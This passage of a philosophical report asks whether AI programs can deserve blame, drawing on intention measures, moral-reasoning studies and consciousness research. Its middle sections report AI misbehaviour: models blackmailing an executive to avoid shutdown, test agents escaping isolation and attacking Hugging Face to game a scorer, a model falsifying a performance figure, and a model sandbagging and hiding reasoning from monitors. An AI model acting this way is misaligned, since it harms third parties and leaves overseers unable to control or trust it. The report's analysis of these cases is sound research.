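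Ward and colleagues say that an agent intentionally causes an outcome if another act would be just as good for the agent, were that act also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Like the earlier definition, theirs allows for sets of outcomes and excludes anything superfluous. They also apply the guarantee only in the circumstances where it is needed. The program therefore intentionally causes the user to watch when he is awake, but not when he is asleep, because then he "watches" whatever it recommends and a guarantee would change nothing. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in their sense, only if its decision is a cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world. So if the whole hospital lost power one night and the program in version (d) knew it, it would not intentionally cause the insulin to spoil that night, however much it wanted this to happen.

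### Measuring intention from behaviour

These definitions refer to an agent's own model of the world, which is hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, whether someone who thinks he is having a heart attack should chew aspirin. GPT-4 said he should call for emergency help and not treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

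Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares the probability that an agent's way of acting will reach a goal with the highest and lowest probabilities that any eligible way of acting would give. The gap between the highest and lowest is the agent's "agency." Its "intention quotient" runs from 0, if it does as little as possible to reach the goal, to 1, if it does as much as possible. In a simulation, Cano Córdoba programmed a car to hit a pedestrian if it got the chance. Along the route that ended in the collision, the quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome. This was not enough evidence of intention by the thresholds he had chosen, so he added 20 variations in conditions such as the slipperiness of the road. The quotient then passed his threshold of 0.75.

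The variations are also needed to separate aims from side effects. On an ordinary night, the programs in versions (c) and (d) do equally much to spoil the insulin, so both have a quotient of 1 for that result. The two programs behave differently only in unusual situations, such as when someone has just moved the insulin. Cano Córdoba therefore claims to find only evidence of intention.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a different kind of measure, the Functional Intentionality Test, which rates a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, each from 0 to 4. The average places the system at one of five levels, from 0 (reactive) to 4 (persistent and self-directed). A hypothetical program that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They suggest that at that level the lawyer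 should have to approve important clauses, and that developers could lower a score by limiting a system's memory, planning or freedom to start tasks. They say the test is not yet validated, and they don't attribute consciousness or moral agency to the systems it rates.

This test describes how a system generally behaves, so it can't show whether the system intended a particular harm. The hospital's program could score 3.0 in all four versions of the case. An average can also hide foresight, the feature that matters most for blame. Ratings of 4, 1, 3, 4 and 3 give the same score as 4, 4, 2, 2 and 3, but the first system has little foresight and the second has the maximum. The test may still help a hospital decide how closely to supervise a program. Even for that purpose, limiting foresight seems risky, because a program that is worse at predicting harm may cause more of it.

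### Reading probabilities and utilities off a neural network

We assumed that the program assigned harm a probability of 0.30. An engineer who opened a neural network would find many numbers, none labelled as a probability of harm or a preference for electricity. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents in general don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation.

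We can't always infer what an agent believes and values from its behaviour, because very different minds can make the same choices. Suppose two programs each gain 20 units from saving electricity. One thinks that switching off raises the probability of illness by 0.01 and counts the man's illness as a loss of 1,450. The other thinks it raises the probability by 0.29 and counts his illness as a loss of 50. Both expect to lose 14.5 units by switching off, which is less than they gain, so both do it. Changing the price of electricity wouldn't help us tell them apart, since each would switch off whenever the saving was worth more than 14.5. But with the same costs as before, the formula gives the first program a score of 0.008 and the second 0.232. We would need other tests, such as telling each program the exact risk and seeing how large a saving it required to switch off, and we would have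 to assume that it believed us.

Ward and colleagues met a version of this problem with GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case teaching him may have been intentional. They prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition of intention for an agent that always acts optimally, even when its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They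 say it is unclear how far language models meet this description.

### Whether the score shows that a system deserves blame

Even if we could read off the right numbers, we could not use the formula to work out whether the outcome was bad. If Bob could have shot Tom but didn't, his degree of "blameworthiness" for Tom's being alive is 1. If the program leaves the refrigerator on, it scores 0.29 for the man's staying well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with good outcomes by defining praise differently, but we have to decide which definition applies. A program can get a high score without believing that illness is bad or holding any other moral belief, though Rosen would say that it is not to blame at all.

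The formula also leaves out how much weight the agent gives the harm. It includes the cost of the alternative, but not the loss of 1,450 or 50 that the two programs assign to the man's illness. Those numbers would be among the most important facts about the programs for Harman and Talbert, who look for too little concern or a judgment that someone doesn't matter.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what they call blameworthiness may be closer to what others call responsibility. Beckers explicitly defines only responsibility, which he takes to be weaker than blame. He also assumes that an AI system controls any act that results from its program running correctly. On that assumption, a program could meet the control condition without being responsive to reasons.

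A short script could use the figures 0.30, 0.01, 20 and 100 from a spreadsheet to decide whether to cut the power. If we treat those figures as the script's beliefs and preferences, the formula gives it a blame score of 0.232, but hardly anyone would resent the script. A defender of the formula can reply that it measures how much blame an agent deserves *if* the agent can deserve any. This is a good reply, but it means the formula can't help us decide between Véliz and Semler. Both could use it to compare human wrongdoers and still disagree about whether the hospital's program can deserve blame.

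## What present AI systems represent, foresee and aim at

So far, this report has stipulated what the hospital's program believes and wants. Real AI agents run on language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to act as assistants. Researchers have begun to test what these models notice, what they can report about themselves and what they pursue. Such tests can show whether a system has some of the abilities that blame is supposed to require, such as recognising a harm and taking it into account, but no such test can show that the system deserves blame.

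### Recognising harm when the case changes

On the account of understanding that Semler uses, someone who understands why it was wrong to spoil the insulin can explain in the same way why it would be wrong to spoil donated blood. Researchers test something similar when they change the details of a moral problem and compare a model's answers. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that the usual tests are too easy because they highlight the morally relevant facts in advance and score only the verdict. They scored five abilities instead: picking out the relevant facts, weighing them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. The six models they tested generally did better than ordinary people on standard dilemmas, but several did worse when the relevant facts lay among irrelevant details. A hospital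 inventory is more like the harder test, since the insulin may be one line among hundreds.

A later paper, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), reports more encouraging results on 1,000 new computer-generated cases from four areas of social life. Each case has a clean version and a version with morally irrelevant noise. Models picked out substantially the same relevant features in both. The noise affected how many features they listed more than what the features were about. Because the method needs no human answers for comparison, it is easy to extend, but a model could score well by missing the same harm in both versions.

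Verdicts seem less stable than lists of features. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgments about everyday disputes by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, but this is little evidence that wording mattered, because 4 to 13 per cent changed when the models were given the same text again. Telling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3 per cent. Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous cases, where people waver too, and a change of narrator can reasonably suggest something new about what happened. Still, whether it was wrong to spoil the insulin shouldn't depend on whether the pharmacist or the patient tells the story. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

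Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that tests have underestimated what models know. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good answer should cover. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed 100 of the dilemmas, they scored between 68 and 72 per cent. When asked to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had, the models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. In a comparison with 11 models, points that only the model listed outnumbered points that only the philosopher listed by more than two to one.

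This is good evidence that the models can produce the relevant considerations. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because the test may mostly reward long lists of standard points. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 86.2 per cent for its checklists, beating Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 53.5 per cent for its ordinary answers.

The difference between the checklists and the ordinary answers also matters for blame. For an agent to be blameworthy, Levy requires that ordinary cues would bring the relevant information to mind without a leading question, and a request for a checklist is a very leading question. Suppose the hospital's program would write "find out whether patients depend on the contents" if someone asked what to consider before switching off a refrigerator, but never considers this while doing the job. It would then be more like a technician who knows to check but forgets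 than one who doesn't know to check.

### Harmful steps after recognising the harm

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers jobs in invented companies. In one scenario, a model in charge of a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and some models from other developers did so nearly as often. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before they attempted it. When the researchers told the models not to use personal information as leverage, blackmail became less common but did not stop.

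*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's definition of agentic misalignment, behaviour in which models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions." "Intentionally" is plausible in one respect, since the models that threatened blackmail did so to avoid being shut down. But the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid it, and the scenario is so contrived that a model might treat it as fiction. It could then know what blackmail is without trying to hurt anyone, like an actor who stabs a colleague with a stage knife. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

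Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a newer experiment with the same scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in it, but internal patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model wrote anything. When the researchers switched off patterns of this kind, the model sometimes made the threat. Switching them off may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. If so, its good behaviour in the unmodified test is poor evidence that it would not blackmail a real executive. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge a related problem with their own test of intention, since a system might show stable and organised goals during an evaluation but not in ordinary use.

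### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and it meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents in the test isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. The researchers had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

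Some of the test's tasks were impossible, which its designers had not intended. Agents with such tasks still looked for a way to get a passing score, and came to treat Hugging Face's systems as a possible source of clues about how the scoring worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. By its count, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents or the group. For about 60 agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer. None of the categories was an aim to harm Hugging Face.

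If these descriptions are right, the agents intended the break-in as a means, much as the program in version (d) might spoil the insulin to make the pharmacy give up on an unreliable refrigerator. One agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, hoped that the company's systems would lead to the software it had to exploit. It told others to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. We would expect this if the attack was only a means, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. The agents also did much of what Bratman associates with intention. They divided up the work, carried out assignments over many hours, and developed signals such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another's steps.

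Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. One kept using access it had no right to, but would not restart or delete the company's machines because it considered that too ethically risky. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Only between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

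Philosophers who disagree about moral ignorance would also disagree about these agents. Harman and Talbert would care most that the agents knew they were breaking into another party's systems without permission. Rosen requires an agent to know that, all things considered, it should not do what it is doing, and an agent that writes "We should continue" seems to have concluded the opposite. It is also unclear whether the agents had moral beliefs at all. "Outside my task" might mean only that the act breaks the rules of the test, just as a chess player can know that a move is illegal without thinking it immoral.

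The agents also took on aims that OpenAI had not given them. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. METR calls this altruism, but some of these agents thought they had little chance of passing anyway. One researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. *Artificial Persons* doubts that present agents have a capacity for a conception of the good, and holds that this capacity must persist over time. An agent that runs for only a few days would have difficulty meeting that requirement, even if it leaves notes for a successor, as some of these agents did.

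The findings about motives are provisional. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check its classification of the 100 agents in detail. They also could not rerun the research model under changed conditions, the usual way to distinguish what an agent aims at from what it merely foresees. OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

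### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text that a model writes for itself as it works. This text is another output of the model rather than a record of its thinking, and it can leave out what influenced a choice or include reasons that had no influence. People's accounts of their own motives can have the same faults, which is why Anscombe wants an explanation to fit the rest of what the person does. By that standard, the Hugging Face transcripts are better evidence than the remarks before a single act of blackmail, since many agents wrote about fooling the scorer and then worked on it for hours or days.

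This kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's more detailed report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

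OpenAI qualifies these results, which come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra concealed its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may simply behave better, but if the system that raised the flags relied on chains of thought, part of the drop might have come from what Astra left out of them.

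Astra also uses "looped Transformers," which pass information through the same layers of the network several times before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

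An agent may have a thought that it leaves out of its written reasoning. In version (c) of the refrigerator case, the program recorded that the insulin would spoil. A later program might foresee the spoiling just as clearly but not record it, and anyone who read only its log would then mistake version (c) for version (b).

### What models can report about themselves

Researchers can also look inside a model for information it has not written down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they identified an internal pattern that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to write that word immediately or later. These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

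In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "soccer." When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby," it answered "rugby." They then divided the model's representation of each item into word patterns and everything else. Swapping the word patterns put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for swapping everything else, which was much the larger part. The model's report therefore seems to depend on the state it describes rather than being just a plausible guess.

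Another experiment shows how limited such self-knowledge may be. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, then wrote the start of its answer, which claimed that it had detected one. When they had planted nothing, the model's most likely next word was "elephant." When they activated the pattern for "lightning" while it read the question, it named lightning, and it named the correct concept in most such trials. The model could often say *which* concept was active, but this doesn't show that it could tell whether anyone had planted a thought.

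The model also uses the same patterns to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" becomes active even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant," the model answers 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changes the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes use the same representation. When researchers remove the patterns altogether, the model still writes fluently but loses almost all its ability to reason in several steps.

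This is close to Levy's requirement that information be easy to retrieve and already guide what the agent does. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything. They point out that the models lack some features that global workspace theory attributes to brains, such as separate specialised processors that compete for access to the workspace.

Knowing that one is thinking of soccer is still very different from knowing what one is doing and why. A more relevant case comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false figures. Anthropic thinks this reveals the model's intentions. It may at least show that the model represented its act as manipulation, which is part of what makes the act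 wrong. But "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for processing data, and we can't tell from the word alone which sense is involved.

The Hugging Face transcripts contain some evidence of first-person awareness, which Sebastián requires for responsibility. METR reports that several agents accidentally set off alarms that others took for real discoveries, then recognised that their own tests had caused the confusion and apologised to the group. The hospital's agent 7 failed to make this kind of connection when it blamed another copy for switching off the refrigerator. However, an agent can evidently recognise an act as its own and still miss the act's most important effect. METR also reports that the agent that set up the main message board seemed to believe that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and apparently did not realise that they were following its example.

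### Imitating talk about harm and representing it

A sceptic can say that models are only imitating when they write about harm. Novels and crime reports are full of people who admit that something is wrong just before they do it, and a model that has learned from such texts will write similar admissions where they are likely to occur. On this reading, a model can write "this is unethical" without representing the harm. On the alternative reading, it writes this because it is in a state that represents the harm, and that state can affect what it does next.

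Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal state of a language model as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state generally distinguishes true claims from false ones, at least on subjects the model knows about.
- Coherence: the claims it marks as true fit together. If it marks "the insulin will spoil" as true, it should mark "the insulin will stay usable" as false.
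- Uniformity: the same kind of state marks truth in different subjects, for example in medicine as well as geography.
- Use: the model relies on the state, so changing the state changes what the model says or does.

A model can meet each of these criteria to varying degrees. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because a state that only tracked how often people assert a claim would also be accurate most of the time.

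The experiments with word patterns provide good evidence of use, but they don't yet identify beliefs, because a belief is a claim that could be true or false and these patterns stand for single words. If the patterns for "insulin" and "danger" were both active, the program might represent either that the insulin is in danger or that it is dangerous. The verdicts that changed with the narrator also count somewhat against coherence, at least for moral claims.

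The Hugging Face agents' behaviour is hard to explain without something like belief. They thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They already had answers that would have passed, but they spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up. A single false belief can explain much of this effort. Even if the agents were imitating people who held that belief, they would have to keep track of it and work out its consequences in new situations, which is most of what Dennett means by having a belief.

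That belief, however, was about a scorer, not harm. In the most relevant result about harm, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine and doesn't seem to know that it is dangerous. The patterns for "warning" and "dangerous" become active while the model is still reading the message. Before its training as an assistant, the same model activated them only when it started to write a reply. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the model may only be getting ready to write "dangerous," since Gurnee and colleagues found the patterns by looking for whatever makes a model likely to write certain words.

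Another of their experiments makes that answer less convincing. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained this directly. Patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" were now active while it worked, and removing them undid most of the improvement, so the patterns had affected what the model did as well as what it was ready to say.

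The sceptic could reply that the model had learned to play an honest character. But to play that character well in a new situation, the model would have to work out who might get hurt and act differently because of it. It would then be imitating a careful person partly by representing the harm, so the two readings are compatible. A philosopher like Véliz can still say that the model doesn't understand the harm, but her reason would be that it has never felt anything.

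A program can also represent a harm without giving it any weight. Suppose an engineer finds patterns linked to patients and danger that are active while the hospital's program reads the inventory. The program switches the refrigerator off whether or not she removes these patterns. It may have taken the danger into account but given more weight to saving electricity, or the patterns may have had no influence on the decision. She could learn more by gradually reducing the amount of electricity saved. If the program gives the danger some weight, then at some level of savings it should leave the refrigerator on with the patterns in place and switch it off without them.

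## Attributing responsibility when consciousness is uncertain

Suppose the engineer's experiment shows that the program gave some weight to the danger to patients, but less than to saving electricity. She still has no idea whether the program feels anything, and even after following the dispute between Véliz and Semler, she can't decide whether feeling matters. But the hospital's managers want to know whether to blame the program.

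The engineer is unsure whether the program is conscious and whether a being has to be conscious to deserve blame. These questions are easy to confuse. Experiments might help answer the first, but no experiment can show what deserving blame requires, and philosophers still disagree about that. In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) hold that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) uses ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific arguments to dispute Levy's claim that experience is unnecessary.

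### Combining the two doubts

We can express each doubt as a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Let r be our credence that responsibility requires phenomenal consciousness, and c our credence that the program is conscious. Let k be our credence that it meets every other condition, such as control over the act and awareness of the harm. If we treat these questions as independent, our credence that the program is responsible should be:

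k × [(1 − r) + r × c]

The program must meet the other conditions whether or not responsibility requires consciousness, so k multiplies everything else. The program can then qualify in two ways. Responsibility might not require consciousness, which has a credence of 1 − r, or it might require consciousness and the program might have it, which has a credence of r × c.

If, to use invented figures, r is 0.6, c is 0.1 and k is 0.5, the result is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.06), or 0.23. Someone certain that responsibility requires consciousness (r = 1) would get 0.05, and someone certain that it doesn't (r = 0) would get 0.5. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the hospital can't use them to decide what to believe about its program, but they do show which doubts affect the result most.

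With these figures, proof that the program feels nothing would lower the result only from 0.23 to 0.20, because most of the 0.23 comes from the possibility that responsibility doesn't require consciousness. Proof that responsibility does require consciousness would lower it to 0.05. The hospital would therefore probably learn more from settling that philosophical question than from a perfect test for consciousness. The other conditions also affect the result. If we accepted Semler's claim that existing AI systems have no mental states, we might set k at 0.02, and the result could not exceed 0.02 even if we were certain that consciousness was unnecessary.

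A credence of 0.23 doesn't mean the program is 23 per cent to blame. If there is a 23 per cent chance that a technician stole some insulin, she is still either guilty or innocent, and we would want more evidence before blaming her at all.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Véliz thinks that responsibility requires consciousness because understanding harm requires experience. If she is right, a program without experience also fails one of the conditions included in k. The formula still works if k leaves aside anything the program might lack because it has no experience. But if k is our overall credence that the program really understands the harm and meets all the other conditions, our doubts about its experience have already lowered k, and the formula counts them twice.

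On that reading, the figures in the illustration are inconsistent. Suppose Véliz's reason is the only one that could make the requirement true. The program can then understand harm only if the requirement is false or the program is conscious, and our credence in that is 0.4 + 0.06, or 0.46. So k can be at most 0.46, not 0.5. And k is already our credence that the program is responsible, so we don't need to multiply it by anything.

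Dependence can also raise the result. If global workspace theory is right, evidence that a program meets Levy's condition on awareness is also evidence that it is conscious. If learning that the program met every other condition would raise our credence that it is conscious from 0.1 to 0.3, we should use 0.3 in the formula, which then gives 0.29.

### The evidence on machine consciousness

The 0.1 in the illustration stands in for the answer to a difficult scientific question. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed approaching that question by working out what several scientific theories of consciousness imply about how a conscious system processes information. Attention schema theory, for instance, implies that the system has a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control that attention. From these implications they derived 14 indicators of consciousness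 and checked AI systems against them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that they concluded no existing system was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building systems that satisfied the indicators.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) gives the more formal version of the method, which uses the indicators to inform c, our credence that a particular system is conscious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports the group's view that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But some of the evidence is newer than the original survey, including the patterns in Claude that several processes share, somewhat as we would expect from global workspace theory.

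*The New AI Consciousness Paper*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why an AI system's own answer about whether it is conscious would be poor evidence. A model that learned from human writing will tend to describe itself as a human would, while the company that sells it has reasons to make it deny being conscious. One group of researchers used a kind of lie detector on models' internal states. Models that claimed to be conscious seemed sincere, and models that denied it seemed to be lying, but this too might come from copying human text. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) also discusses the problem of mimicry.

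The indicator method takes as its working hypothesis computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. This hypothesis is useful because it makes the question testable, but it may be false. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living, organic substrate. If they are right, the hospital's program could satisfy all 14 indicators and feel nothing. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* grants that functionalism allows for conscious AI in principle, but doubts that we are in a position to judge that any specific system is conscious.

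Another worry is what Browning and Veit call the extrapolation problem, which *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) discusses. Researchers who have validated an indicator on humans need further assumptions before they can apply it to an animal or a machine. With humans, they can check the indicator because they have independent grounds for saying who is conscious and when. No one has independently established any machine's consciousness, so researchers have no such check for machines. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds other theories to make the method less dependent on functionalism, including some on which consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure or on its being an organism. This makes the list of indicators fairer to the critics, but researchers still have no independent way to check those indicators in machines.

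These disputes explain why reasonable people can disagree so much about c. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in functionalism, and thinks the program has a 0.2 chance of being conscious if functionalism is true and no chance otherwise. Her value for c is then 0.1, while a convinced biological naturalist would set c at almost 0 for the same program.

### Burdens of proof

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose presuming that AI systems are not conscious until proven otherwise, and compare this to the presumption of innocence. Overturning the presumption would take both broad, though not unanimous, agreement among researchers and a formal legal process. Their reasons are partly practical. If people thought an AI system was conscious, its operators might hesitate to shut it down in an emergency,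 and companies might shift responsibility for accidents onto it.

The proposal concerns AI systems as possible victims, and it doesn't settle whether to blame them. Presuming that a system isn't conscious means setting c to 0 in the formula, which still leaves k × (1 − r), or 0.20 in the illustration. To presume that the system isn't to blame either, we would have to add that responsibility requires consciousness.

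Semler rejects that claim and thinks the burden of proof lies with those who defend it. Since Zhou and colleagues assign a burden concerning c, and Semler assigns one concerning r, someone could accept both. They would presume that the hospital's program feels nothing, and also that this does not excuse it. Whether they blamed the program would then depend entirely on whether it met the other conditions. If they also agreed with Semler about existing systems, they would not blame any of those systems.

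The comparison with the presumption of innocence is also slightly odd, because that presumption protects the accused. A presumption of no consciousness protects an AI system from blame, at least among people who accept the consciousness requirement, but leaves it unprotected against almost everything else. Zhou and colleagues conclude that considerations of consciousness give people no reason to worry about hurting AI systems. They add that terminating a system should be permissible by default, even if it proved to be conscious.

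A burden of proof determines who has to argue next, but it doesn't establish what is true or how bad a mistake would be. We presume that people accused of crimes are innocent largely because we think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. To justify a presumption about machines, we would need to compare the possible mistakes in a similar way.

### Judging by behaviour, and choosing practices

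John Danaher would set aside what goes on inside a machine. Under his "ethical behaviourism," if a robot consistently behaves like a being we agree has moral status, we should give it the same status. This proposal is about moral patients too, but Johansson judges agents by their behaviour in a similar way. Under this policy, the hospital would treat its program as it treats a technician if the program behaved like one, for example by explaining its actions, admitting fault and taking more care afterwards.

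A thought experiment at the start of Semler's thesis makes this policy attractive. An extraterrestrial called TJ comes to Earth, speaks English and gets on with people, but scientists can't yet determine how its insides work. Semler asks whether TJ's status as a moral agent would change if we later learned that its brain was made of gummy worms. If TJ had been a considerate neighbour for years, many of us would be inclined to say no.

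But an apology from TJ for breaking a window would be surprising unless TJ had something like our idea of being at fault. The hospital's program might only be imitating the apologies in its training data. Semler makes a related objection to Mark Coeckelbergh, who points out that we also rely on appearances with other people. She replies that we already know human beings are conscious when we interpret their behaviour, but we can't assume this of an AI system.

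Behaviour is much better evidence about the other conditions. If the program leaves the refrigerator on whenever it learns that a patient depends on the contents, even in new situations, that is direct evidence of whether it responds to reasons. So the policy seems sensible for estimating k but weak for estimating c.

Behdadi and Munthe propose that we ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking whether machines are moral agents. They would answer by weighing ethical considerations, such as the value of the machine's work and the danger it poses to others. For very advanced machines, they suggest a comparison with how we gradually come to treat children as responsible. This approach allows a different answer for each practice. We ask a four-year-old why she hit her brother long before we would resent her for it, and the hospital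 might likewise ask its program for reasons without resenting it.

One difficulty, called the demarcation problem, is that any criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some people who should be included, and loosening it to include them may admit machines that should be excluded. For example, requiring agents to explain their conduct well would exclude many adults and admit most language models.

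More fundamentally, we may not be able to choose the right practices without first knowing what the participants deserve. Some philosophers think we could hold machines responsible whenever doing so served valuable social goals. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should then also hold infants responsible if that had social value. We surely shouldn't, and the obvious explanation is that infants don't deserve it. If desert matters for infants, it should matter for machines too, so we still need to ask what makes something capable of deserving blame.

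### The costs of getting it wrong

The figures in the illustration also give us a credence for each combination of consciousness and responsibility:

| | Responsible | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Not conscious | 0.18 | 0.72 |

On these figures, the program is most likely neither conscious nor responsible. Blaming it would do it no harm, but might distract people from those who made or used it. Véliz worries that treating algorithms as moral agents would help their developers escape blame. Zhou and colleagues add that companies might design systems to seem conscious to shield themselves. Danaher has pointed out that injured people may want retribution from a robot that is not a suitable target for it. The people who did deserve their anger would then go unnoticed.

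Presuming that AI programs are not conscious would not be enough to prevent this. A company could accept the presumption and argue, as Semler might, that its program felt nothing but understood what it was doing. A better safeguard is to remember that blaming one party need not reduce the blame another deserves. Even if the program were guilty, that would not excuse its developers, just as the arsonist's guilt does not excuse the landlord who paid him.

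The opposite mistake is to excuse a program that does deserve blame. The injured man would be told, in effect, that only a malfunction had hurt him, when an agent had wronged him. The hospital might also decide that somebody must be responsible and blame an innocent employee, which would be unjust to someone who can certainly suffer.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some suggest that people could fill it by agreeing in advance to take responsibility for a machine. Behdadi and Munthe see a problem with this if the machine is itself a moral agent that deserves blame, because a person's agreement to take responsibility would not make the machine less blameworthy. Similarly, a woman who declares herself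 responsible for what her brother did does not make him less guilty.

Punishing the program could make a mistake about its responsibility much worse, because the program might be able to suffer. In the illustration, there is a 0.1 chance that it is conscious, and in half of those cases it is not responsible. If its experiences can feel bad, punishing it in those cases would be like beating the bear that robbed the campers.

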